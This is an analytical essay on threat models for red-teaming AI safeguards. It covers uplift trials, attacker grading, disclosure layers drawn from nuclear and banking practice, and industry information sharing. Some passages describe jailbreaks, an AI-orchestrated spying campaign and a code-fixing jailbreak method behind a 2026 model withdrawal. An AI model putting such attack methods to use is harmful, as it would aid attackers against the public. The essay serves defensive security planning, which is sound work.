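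How much AI helps an attacker may depend as much on which model they use as on the model's age. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials since 2023. Several trials with 30 or fewer participants or teams found no significant effect. One later trial reported an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released at the same time. Describing an attacker as "a novice with AI" is therefore no more precise than "a low-skilled actor" unless the author names the model.

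### What a model can't supply

Defenders of the existing tiers can argue that attackers have always been limited less by knowledge than by money, materials, a reliable group and practical skill, none of which a chatbot provides.

The laboratory trial supports this argument more strongly than its headline figures suggest. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and unlimited attempts, and some of the tasks were simplified. About 94% still failed to complete the core sequence. A real attacker would also have to buy supplies, set up a laboratory and carry out the full versions of the simplified tasks, all without attracting attention.

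There is also some support for tiers in the hacking data. The account with the highest possible risk score, 100, belonged to a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. Guru and colleagues stress that the campaign used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, so counting techniques would not have singled it out. But Anthropic describes the campaign as state-sponsored, so the old approach of grading attackers by their backing would have put it near the top.

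Physical obstacles matter much less in hacking than in weapons work, because a hacker's main materials are a computer and an internet connection. AISI's average automated attack run cost about $10. Hacking is also mostly desk work, where Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit. Their trial was about biology, so it doesn't show that novices can now hack well, but its result is a reason to trust skill tiers less for cyberattacks than for biological attacks.

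The argument from practical skill may also weaken. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that laboratory work may become possible to automate. An attacker could then send instructions to a machine instead of learning to handle cells. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have already outperformed the median expert on some laboratory-automation tasks. The attacker would still need access to an automated laboratory, whose owner could check customers and their orders. Access would then limit attackers more than skill would, so the infrastructure tier would matter more.

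Experts may gain from AI too, which would help preserve the order of the tiers. The review suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. GovAI likewise expects agents to let experts test many more designs. Hong and colleagues found no effect of previous biology experience on one task, but almost all their participants were near the bottom of the scale, so their trial can't show how much a model would help an expert.

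### Grading attackers with and without a model

One response is to give each attacker two knowledge grades, one without a model and one with it. Both trials suggest that the second grade should depend on the type of work. For example, a hypothetical profile might grade a novice as P1 without a model, P3 with a named model when writing a plan, and still P1 with that model when working in a laboratory. Unlike a single grade, a format like this can represent the results of both trials.

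The aided grade also depends on how well the person uses the model. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models often did worse than the models alone. On one molecular biology test, the novices scored 0.25 and the best model scored 0.49. Better training for novices or a better interface could therefore raise their scores without any improvement in the models. Zhang's matrix counts skill at using models as part of technical sophistication (S), so a test designer should set S and P together.

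Measuring aided grades can take a lot of time and many participants. The laboratory trial took eight weeks and still had little chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, a trial with the same control-group completion rate would need more than 600 people for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. A developer would have to repeat the trial with people at several levels of knowledge, and probably with several models. Desk studies need fewer resources, so aided grades are more practical for planning and hacking than for laboratory work.

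Even without exact grades, recording model access keeps red teams from overestimating a defence. A defence that holds against a strong attacker profile should also hold against weaker ones, provided that the weaker attackers don't have a tool the red team lacked. If four experienced hackers fail to break in without AI, a novice with a capable agent might still succeed. The red team should have at least as good a model as the attackers it represents, and permission to use it just as freely.

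### Grading by the stage reached

Another response is to grade attackers by how far they get. Among the banned accounts, lateral movement was the strongest single marker of risk. The 54 people who used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

This finding is less impressive than it appears. Guru and colleagues say their scoring gives the most weight to activities such as lateral movement, so people who do them will tend to score higher by design. They removed skill from the score before testing whether skill predicted it, but they report no similar adjustment for stage.

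The marker may not last, either. Anthropic says it is "already eroding" because more attackers are using AI inside a victim's network. Between the two halves of the study, the use of AI to look for accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Once most attackers use AI in the later stages of an attack, doing so will no longer distinguish the dangerous ones.

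Anthropic expects the software that attackers build around a model to be a more durable sign. In the spying campaign, the attackers connected Claude to hacking tools and let it carry out many stages in a row, with human input at only a few key moments. ATT&CK has no entry for this, and Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE. Zhang's matrix already covers part of it, because S3 describes attackers who build tools and workflows around models. But Anthropic's expectation rests heavily on one campaign. Attackers may also soon be able to download such software, and having it would then be weak evidence of skill.

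Recording stages works well in experiments, where researchers can see everyone, including those who fail. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on all but the final step of one task. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results, because a person who fails an early step also misses the later ones. Using a statistical model, they still estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further, which a simple count of finishers would have missed.

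An attacker who gets further isn't necessarily more dangerous, however, because someone who completes nine steps out of ten may still have nothing that works. Stages are also hard to use before a test, because an organiser can hire people by their level of skill but not by the stage they will reach. They are better suited to reporting what happened, like the Common Criteria's ratings of attacks, than to deciding which attackers to imitate.

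### Reviewing tiers when models change

Developers could also review their tiers whenever a much better model appears. Hong and colleagues argue more generally that biosecurity policy has to be "an adaptive, evidence-based process" because results for current models soon become outdated.

Their own trial shows how hard it would be to keep up with new models. During its eight weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model, which the researchers gave to the participants. The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared almost six months later. A review that waited for a full laboratory trial of each model would usually describe models that attackers had already replaced.

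A faster review could start with knowledge tests and short desk studies, and order a laboratory trial only when those results rise sharply. But a model might improve at practical coaching without improving much on written tests, so the developer should also schedule some trials regardless of the scores. The review has to cover every model that attackers can easily get, including competitors' models and open weights, because an attacker who finds one company's safeguards inconvenient can use another model.

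If a committee redefined the tiers every six months, a laboratory couldn't compare this year's test against a P2 attacker with last year's. It would be better to keep the definitions fixed, since "knows the concepts and can follow a protocol" describes a person equally well before and after a new model comes out. The reviewers could instead update a separate, dated statement of what people in each tier can do with the models then available.

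For example, the success rate of P1 attackers using any public model on a certain practice break-in might be 5% in the June statement and 30% in the December one. A laboratory that had tested its defences only against unaided beginners would then know it needed to repeat the test, even though neither the beginners nor its defences had changed.

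## Dividing a threat model into what can be published and what cannot

A laboratory that wants others to reuse its threat models has to decide which parts are safe to release. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous, and so can a general idea, because a capable reader may work out the details alone.

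Drawing attention to something already public can also add risk. Attackers have many options, and defenders who publish which ones worry them most shorten the search. Suppose a group knows 50 possible ways into a laboratory, only one of which works, and needs a week to try each. Finding the one that works will take 25.5 weeks on average. If a published threat model lists five routes as especially worrying, and the working one is among them, trying those five first cuts the average to three weeks, even if the document doesn't explain how to carry out any of them.

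Bostrom catalogues these harms without estimating how common they are or weighing them against the benefits of openness, so his paper can't settle what a laboratory should publish. It does help to show what to look for. A threat model can leak three sorts of information:

- How to attack. A working prompt or procedure is useful against every organisation with the same weakness.
- Where a particular defender is weak. If one laboratory doesn't check visitors' bags at night, that fact helps only against that laboratory, and only until it starts checking.
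- What the defender knows about real attackers. A gang that reads an accurate account of its own plans may realise that somebody is intercepting its messages.

These leaks need different precautions. Removing the laboratory's name may hide its weaknesses, but a working attack is just as useful to a reader who doesn't know where the testers first tried it. Removing the technical details of an attack doesn't protect an informant if the text still gives the gang's budget and only one person could have known it.

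### A public outline with secret numbers

Nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. A design basis threat is a description of the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (the NRC) has included such descriptions in its rules since 1979. It revised them after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) explains how it divides the information:

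1. NRC staff assess current threats with intelligence and police agencies. These assessments contain classified material.
2. The Commission selects the attackers that private guards could reasonably be expected to face, and puts their general attributes in a public regulation.
3. It puts specifics, such as exact weapons and ammunition, in restricted "adversary characteristics documents". Only people with clearance and a need to know can read them.
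4. Each site uses both to write its own security plan, and the NRC tests power plants' defences in mock attacks.

The regulation's *Purpose and scope* section, which anyone can read on the government's eCFR website, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed, know which equipment to target and may have inside help. They may carry automatic weapons and explosives, travel by land or water, and attack in one group or several. The rule also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. It does not specify the number of attackers or the size of the bomb.

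The NRC published its method for choosing the number of attackers that sites must defend against. Its staff analysed the size of the groups behind hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the rare very large ones, and separately studied attacks on protected sites and terrorists' training manuals. Some commenters objected that sites did not have to defend against 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September. The NRC replied that one official report had counted four separate hijackings, although the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. People could therefore debate the method without learning the number itself.

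The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* recommends protecting any design basis threat as sensitive information if a state uses it to design or evaluate security. But the guide's appendix contains a public blank form with spaces for the number of attackers, their funding (low or high), their willingness to die, their software tools and their ability to influence suppliers. States can all use this form without revealing their answers. AI laboratories could also share a blank form, which would make their threat models easier to compare for anyone allowed to see the completed versions.

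The IAEA also tells authors to ignore a site's existing defences when judging what attackers can do, since the operator might later remove those defences. As a side benefit, the profile is safer to share because it reveals less about how the site protects itself. Some of that benefit disappears when the authors later adapt the profile to the site's location, design and local threats.

A regulator can also keep the threat model to itself and give operators only a list of required defences. The IAEA suggests that this may suit material whose theft or sabotage would do less damage. Operators then have no secret to leak, but they know nothing about the attacker, so they can't adapt their defences or design a realistic red-team exercise.

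### Threat reports for individual banks

Financial regulators tailor the threat model to each firm. In CBEST, a testing scheme the Bank of England launched in 2014, an intelligence company first studies the firm much as an attacker would. It looks for exposed systems and useful facts about staff, and writes a targeting report. It also writes a threat intelligence report, which describes the groups likely to attack the firm and sets out scenarios based on them. A separate team of testers turns the scenarios into a plan of attack.

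The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018, and the binding European rules for testing banks follow it closely. TIBER-EU adds an optional first step, in which a country commissions a general report on threats to its financial sector. An intelligence company then narrows this to a targeted report on one bank, and the testers use that report to build their scenarios.

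A sector report is much less risky to share than a targeted report on one bank. The sector report might warn that criminals are interested in payment systems, which is useful to every bank and tells criminals little. The targeted report might name the payment server criminals would attack and the employee whose password they would steal. A leak could expose all three sorts of information at once, so only a few people at the bank, the testing companies and the supervising authority see the targeted report.

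The nuclear approach makes sites easier to compare than the banking approach does, but its tests are less realistic. The NRC refused a commenter's request for a separate design basis threat for every plant because it wanted comparable plants to face the same attackers. It preferred to use each plant's security plan to address local differences. AI laboratories could combine the two approaches by agreeing on a common attacker and keeping each laboratory's scenario confidential.

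### Describing a method without explaining it

A threat model may also need to mention attackers' methods. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue describes these at several levels of detail. A tactic is the attacker's immediate aim, a technique is a general way of achieving it, and a procedure is what a particular attacker did.

MITRE uses the same structure in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. "Reconnaissance" is a tactic, searching open technical databases is a technique, and reading the target's technical blogs is a sub-technique, or narrower version of that technique. A procedure would add which posts a particular group read, what it learned and how it used this in an attack.

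Red teams can use the catalogue's labels as shorthand. A report could list the twelve techniques the testers tried, and readers could look up each label without learning how the testers carried out the techniques. A list of the four techniques that worked would be much more sensitive, even with no more technical detail, because it would show attackers the laboratory's weak points.

The levels of detail don't exactly match levels of secrecy. MITRE also publishes short examples of procedures, taken from reports that are already public. A new method may not have a label at all. Zhang says both catalogues are organised around observed behaviour and look back at past attacks. This is slightly overstated for ATLAS, which marks some techniques only as "Feasible", but the limit is real. A red team that invents a method also has to name it, and the name may give away the idea.

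### What the markings enforce

Once an author has decided who may see each part of a threat model, they need to tell the recipients. Many security teams do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to computer security incidents. The current version dates from 2022.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
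| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The difference between the two amber labels matters for red-teaming. If a laboratory sends its testing company a document marked TLP:AMBER, the company may pass it to other clients who need it to protect themselves, which could include a rival laboratory. TLP:AMBER+STRICT forbids sharing the document with those clients.

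These labels work only if people respect them. They don't encrypt anything and have no legal force of their own, so if a recipient ignores one, the sender can do little except stop sharing. A contract can add financial penalties. US nuclear sites have stronger protection because much of their restricted material is "Safeguards Information". Disclosing it without authorisation can lead to civil or criminal penalties, though no penalty can make a leaked procedure secret again.

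STIX 2.1, a format for sharing threat information, lets an author attach markings that restrict sharing to a whole record or to individual fields. A laboratory could keep one file in which anyone may read the attacker's budget but only a few people may read the scenario. Software can remove the restricted fields before sending the file. The scenario can still leak if the author repeats it in an unmarked description or if the recipient's software ignores the markings. The format also can't prevent people from copying what they have read.

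STIX also has standard vocabularies for describing attackers. Besides type, role and sophistication, an author can record an attacker's motive, such as revenge or ideology, and grade its resources on a scale that runs from "individual" through "club", "contest", "team" and "organization" to "government". But the vocabularies are open, so authors may use their own terms, and two laboratories could exchange valid files that their software cannot compare. The scale also has no figures. An OC3 group would probably be a "team", but the author would have to record its ten people, several months and $1 million elsewhere.

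### An OC3 exercise in three layers

A disclosure layer is a part of a threat model written for one audience, with a rule on what it may contain. The table divides the threat model for the invented OC3 exercise, in which ten testers try to steal a laboratory's weights, into three layers. This division is an illustration, not an established standard. "Vetted parties" are outsiders, such as other laboratories, government testers and auditors, whom the laboratory has checked and who have agreed to restrictions.

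| Field | Public | Shared among vetted parties | Held by the laboratory | Reason for the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Ten professionals, two of whom know AI infrastructure | Evidence of their skills | Their names | Readers need to judge the team's strength, while names could expose testers to pressure |
| Time | 4 weeks of research, then 16 of attack | When the team reached each stage | The dates, until the exercise ends | Staff who knew the dates would be more alert than usual |
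| Budget | $1 million, plus the cost of matching the group's infrastructure | How the team divided it | Payments to suppliers | The total describes the attacker, while payments can reveal tools and targets |
| Starting access | None, with an ordinary login after 6 weeks if needed | The employee's type of job | The account and its permissions | An attacker could look for the same account |
| Attempts | One exercise | Techniques tried, by catalogue label | A log of every route | The log is a guide to attacking the laboratory |
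| Permissions | Methods allowed and excluded | Limits on each method | Buildings, systems and suppliers by name | Readers need to know what went untested, but not where it is |
| Who knows | A small control team and the board | The team's roles | Names | An attacker could impersonate or deceive a named person |
| Success | A dummy file the size of the weights leaves the network; the result, after repairs | The furthest stage reached | The file's exact size, location and protection | The goal is obvious, but the details would help a thief plan |
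| Near misses | That the team recorded them | What the team lacked, for repaired flaws | All unrepaired flaws | An unrepaired flaw may need only a little more work |
| Repairs | The deadlines, and whether the laboratory met them | Types of flaw, after a retest | The repair plan | Deadlines allow outside scrutiny, while the plan lists current weaknesses |
| Containment | Someone can halt the attack at any hour | The procedure for warning outsiders | The contact's details and the full list of malware | A real attacker could call off the defenders or disguise an attack as the test |

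The biggest departure from nuclear practice is publishing the size of the attacking team. Secrecy makes more sense at a nuclear plant, because a gang that learned the guards prepare for eight attackers could bring twelve. Hackers gain much less from knowing that a laboratory tested itself against a team of ten, because extra people can't overwhelm a password check as they can a guard force. RAND has also already published its definition of OC3, so a laboratory that uses RAND's figures reveals nothing about its own intelligence on real attackers.

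Publishing the figures reveals to a state that the laboratory hasn't shown it can resist an OC4 operation, and a thief choosing between laboratories might pick the one with the weakest published test. But withholding the figures probably wouldn't deter a capable state, and nobody outside the laboratory could interpret a clean result without them. Thieves would have less to compare if all laboratories published the same minimum standard.

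The case for listing the excluded methods is less clear. The list keeps readers from overrating a test that found no problems, but it also tells attackers that nobody tested the suppliers. Attackers already know that companies have suppliers, so the laboratory can reduce the danger by publishing the general exclusion and withholding the suppliers' names.

### Tests to apply before release

A reviewer needs a way to decide about items that the table doesn't cover. For the public layer, each sort of leak suggests a question:

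- Could a reader act on this without finding anything further? If so, it is exploit detail, and the laboratory shouldn't publish it.
- Could another laboratory truthfully publish the same sentence? If not, the reviewer should check what it reveals about this one.
- Could a real attacker recognise itself in the description, or work out how the defender learned about it?

The first question is too lenient by itself. The list of five worrying routes would pass because a reader would still have to make one of them work, but the list could shorten an attacker's search from months to weeks. The reviewer should also ask whether a reader would learn from the item where to look.

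An item belongs in the layer shared among vetted parties if the recipient needs it to run, check or compare an exercise, and if an attacker who got it through a leak should still have to find a working weakness. A description of a repaired flaw usually qualifies, provided that other organisations don't have the same flaw, but a description of an unrepaired flaw doesn't, however trustworthy the recipient is.

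The laboratory should delete any material it holds that no named person needs for a repair or a retest, and make sure that the testing company does the same, because a complete log of a successful exercise may be the most useful document a thief could steal.

Suppose the testers found that a recruiter's login opened a folder containing plans of the data centre. The laboratory keeps the account name and the folder's location private while it fixes the permissions. After a successful retest, it can tell vetted parties that an employee in a non-technical job had unnecessary access to building plans. It can tell the public that the exercise found excessive access permissions and that it has corrected them. Both versions are safer to share than the original finding because they are less specific and the laboratory has fixed the weakness.

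### Harmless facts that combine

Even if each sentence passes these tests, the sentences together can still reveal a secret. Attackers already exploit this by searching a company's papers and blogs for clues about its models, as MITRE describes.

Readers could piece together an exercise report in the same way. Suppose a laboratory discloses that its dummy file was two terabytes. A tester later mentions in a talk that copying the file out took ten days, and an auditor writes in a summary that no alarm went off. Anyone who reads all three learns that 200 gigabytes a day can leave the network unnoticed.

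Anonymity also offers less protection when few organisations take part. The Bank of England can publish the common weaknesses found in CBEST tests without naming firms, because many firms have taken part. If an industry group reported that one of five AI laboratories had failed an exercise, and four announced that they had passed, readers would know which one had failed.

A laboratory can partly address this problem by having the same person review each new release together with everything it has already published. Giving ranges instead of exact figures also helps, but the ranges should stay the same from one report to the next. If one report puts the file between one and three terabytes and the next puts it between two and five, a reader can infer that an unchanged file is between two and three. Neither precaution accounts for facts that other people publish later, so a laboratory should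 also withhold details of little use to readers, even when they look harmless.

Omissions can also reveal information. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an attacker who notices them may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. Writing "we have removed one technique involving the backup system" in a report directs attackers to the backup system. It is safer to withhold the same fields from every report, whether or not they contain anything alarming.

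### Whether the public layer is too vague

Removing details can also leave a threat model that rules out almost nothing. The nuclear rules, for example, used to refer to "several persons" and a "small group", and the NRC concluded that these subjective phrases did little to make the rule clearer.

Commenters also objected to the phrase "one or more teams". They argued that "or" let a plant prepare for one team and ignore the possibility of several, and cited a 2005 decision by a licensing board. The NRC didn't necessarily accept that the phrase was ambiguous, but it changed the wording anyway. Sites must now be able to defend against a single group, several groups, separate individuals, and a mixture of groups and individuals. The new wording makes the requirement clearer but still gives no numbers.

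Even with careful wording, two tests could look identical to the public but differ greatly in difficulty. A force of four people could attack in every one of these ways, and so could a force of forty. The public rules also describe the same attackers for sabotage as for theft of nuclear material, although the restricted documents differ on how sites should prepare for each, and the NRC classifies those differences.

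Publishing the team's size, time and budget avoids most of this problem for an AI laboratory. To check whether the public layer is precise enough, the laboratory could give it to two testing companies and ask each for a plan and a price. If one proposes two people for a week and the other ten people for four months, the public layer is too vague. This check would cost very little compared with the exercise itself.

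### Whether secrecy hides a weak test

A laboratory could also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. It might withhold details that would be useless to attackers but would show that the testers were inexperienced or that the rules were too restrictive.

The NRC faced a version of this accusation when some commenters called its approach "secret rulemaking" because it could change the restricted details without telling the public. The industry also objected and wanted the restricted documents incorporated into the rule so that companies would have a say in any changes. The NRC replied that the public text contained every binding requirement and that the restricted documents were only guidance. It had shown drafts to an industry association and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois, which had clearance and a need to know, but not to its other critics.

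This reply is correct as a point of law but only partly answers the complaint. The NRC noted that the public had been free to suggest how many attackers sites should prepare for; people had no way of knowing whether their suggestions were higher or lower than the real figure. The NRC also said it had ignored cost when setting the public requirements but might consider the relative cost of different methods when writing the restricted details. The IAEA goes further and accepts that weighing costs against benefits may lower the capabilities a state assumes its attackers have. There may be good reasons for this, but an outsider can't tell a sensible compromise from an attempt to save money.

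The public part of the rule did allow some scrutiny. About 820 of the 919 comments asked for physical barriers or similar protection against attacks from the air. The NRC declined to make private guards responsible for stopping aircraft, saying this would take military weapons. The commenters didn't get what they wanted, but they could see that the guards were not expected to stop aircraft and could take the matter up with other parts of government. An AI laboratory that publishes which threats it excludes gives its critics the same opportunity.

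Someone outside the laboratory has to read the whole specification, including the confidential parts, and state publicly whether the exercise matched the published description. The laboratory should also be unable to weaken the plan during the exercise. Zhang compares fixing the definition of the attacker in advance to the way medical researchers write an analysis plan before a trial.

A laboratory can prove that it wrote a plan before an exercise and did not change it, without publishing the plan. Before the exercise, it runs the document through a standard program that produces a short code, called a cryptographic hash, and publishes the code. Any later change to the document would produce a different code, so a vetted auditor can check that the plan is the original. The laboratory should add a long random number to the document first. Without it, an attacker who knew everything in the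 document except a team size between 1 and 100 could produce all 100 possible codes and see which one matched. The auditor still has to judge whether the plan was any good, because the code shows only that it stayed the same.

### Why biology may need stricter limits

The release tests assume that many weaknesses become safe to discuss once somebody has fixed them. This is normal in computer security, where the person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, the developer writes a patch, and they publish the details after users have had time to install it.

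Suppose a flaw affects 10,000 computers, and each month the owners of half the still-vulnerable computers install the patch. After three months only 1,250 are still vulnerable, so waiting that long before publishing protects almost nine-tenths of the original 10,000. Publication then helps other developers avoid the same mistake.

A biological vulnerability can't be patched as quickly as a software flaw. If someone published a way to make a virus more dangerous, people would stay vulnerable until researchers had developed a vaccine or treatment and enough people had received it. Delaying publication by three months might protect nobody. Many people therefore argue that biological detail needs stricter limits than cyber detail, and that some of it should never be public.

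The subject of a safeguard test affects which of its details can be published. A laboratory can publish that it tested a model with 30 novices for 20 hours each, whether the subject was hacking or virology. But in a biological test, the list of near misses could be dangerous to share even with vetted parties, because it shows what the testers lacked and therefore what a real attacker would need to look for. The laboratory might share only the number of near misses and let a few specialists see the list on its own premises.

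Strict limits hinder researchers who develop vaccines and treatments, because they also need to know what makes a pathogen dangerous. The contrast with computing is also limited. Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. For more than a decade, researchers have studied altered images that fool image-recognition systems, and they have made little progress against them. Ordinary computing also has a few lasting problems like this, including Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors.

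For such cases, Sinha and colleagues recommend longer delays before disclosure and coordination among more of the affected organisations. They also suggest treating a general weakness separately from each specific attack that uses it. A developer might block one harmful prompt within a day, but publishing it could still teach readers to write others that exploit the same weakness.

Limits on publication should depend on whether a fix exists, how soon it will reach the people at risk, and how much harm an attacker could do before then. Most of the dangerous biological detail calls for strict limits on all three counts. So does a method for getting dangerous biological help from an open-weight model, because the developer can't fix copies already downloaded.

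## Who shares threat models with whom

Most sharing of information about attackers is voluntary, either between companies or between a company and a government. California and the European Union also impose legal duties that cover developers' policies on severe risks. The table lists the main routes in late 2026.

| Route | Who receives the information | What they receive | Descriptions of attackers | Basis |
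|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six companies | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Allowed, in no fixed format that is public | Voluntary |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | Anyone | General advice on threat modelling | Headings to fill in, without figures | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's arrangements with the US government | Several agencies | Early access to models, news of serious misuse | Real attackers, through threat reports | Voluntary |
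| Anthropic's work with the UK's AISI | AISI | Access to test safeguards before release | No public account | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone | The developer's risk policy | Often vague | Law |
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | The developer's risk policy | Often vague in the public versions | One way to comply with a law |

### What six companies exchange

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed the first information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary exchange between firms, whose experts and lawyers helped define its scope. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

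They may share information about weaknesses in models, threats, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping with biological weapons. The weaknesses include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and the threats include possible attackers and their methods. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, which include "threat actor profiling" and red-teaming.

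An adversary profile would therefore fit the agreement well, but it is unclear whether the companies exchange any. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could be used for good or harm. It considers some of its material too sensitive to publish. A participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complains that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

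Information about a particular attacker can be valuable even without a graded profile. In the earlier example, a ban after 20 attempts limited an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt to an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. The same attacker would get 120 attempts and a 70% chance by moving through all six companies. If the first company warns the others in time, the chance stays at 18%. But such a warning covers one account or group and soon goes out of date. It doesn't help a company decide how many testers to hire, which is the purpose of a profile.

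The Frontier Model Forum's report on cyber risks advises developers to state the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and to consider attackers from novices to advanced state-linked groups. It recommends that each scenario specify the attacker, the weakness, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. The list is sensible, but the advice on threat modelling sets no figures for people, money or time, so two companies could follow all of it and still produce profiles that nobody can compare. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes better threat modelling as work that members are still doing.

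Other channels are at an earlier stage. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reported that the Open Secure AI Alliance was planning a Shared AI Findings Exchange. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that his company had been working for several weeks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework, but he gave no details of its content.

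### What passes between developers and governments

Developers' main US partner is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Department of Commerce. The Forum's director told Congress that many developers have voluntary channels with the US government, including with CAISI (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) contains the most specific promises of the documents compared here. Anthropic says it will give US agencies early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It also promises to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to show them its threat reports before publishing them.

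These reports describe people who have already tried to misuse a model, so they are useful evidence for an adversary profile. But Anthropic does not promise to give officials the profiles it uses in its own tests. If CAISI tests safeguards against a patient expert and Anthropic has tested them against an impatient beginner, the two may report different results without knowing why.

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AISI, private firms and its own staff red-team the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The statement doesn't specify which attackers they imitated.

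Far less information seems to go from governments to developers. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that governments start sharing classified intelligence about attackers with laboratories. Its experts ranked better information and incident sharing second in importance, after a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

### What the law requires

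California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework on severe risks, the kind of policy Zhang compared. According to Stelling and colleagues, the framework must also cover models a company uses only internally. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI that poses "systemic risk". Providers can show that they comply by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a risk-management framework that meets set criteria. The Act's duties apply whether or not a provider signs.

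Both sets of rules require a developer to show its risk policy to someone outside the company, but neither of these duties requires it to send its full threat models to other laboratories. The California fine may even discourage precision. A company that promises to test against "ten professionals for four months" could break its promise by hiring eight, while it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to test against "sophisticated attackers".

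Stelling and colleagues' scores give some idea of how much developers had put in writing by December 2025. They scored each company on each of their weighted criteria, 780 scores in all, and with each score they recorded the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

One group of criteria covers how companies identify risks, including whether they model how a risk would lead to harm. A published threat model would count most directly toward this group. The median score was 16%, the lowest of the four groups. A company that copied the best existing practice on each of these criteria would have scored 47%.

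The scores measure written commitments rather than their quality or what companies do in practice. Several developers have since revised their policies, so their scores may be out of date.

US law may soon require more testing of new models. InfoCom reports that OpenAI supports the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would make laboratories submit new models to independent evaluators. A group of senators is drafting another bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce order safety tests before a model's release. Evaluators with legal powers would still need to decide which attacker to imitate.

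### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a government and a developer publicly disagreed about how dangerous a jailbreak was. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. An official confirmed that the Department of Commerce had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company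 Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific reason, and officials offered only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and read the report after Anthropic showed it to her, wrote, "It's not a jailbreak." She said the researchers had used prompts that defenders need. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) adds that Amazon would not discuss its contacts with governments and that the Department of Commerce did not immediately respond to questions.

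Anthropic first reported that the model had found a few minor, previously known flaws. It later added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then the company had tested other models, and it reported that several weaker ones could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

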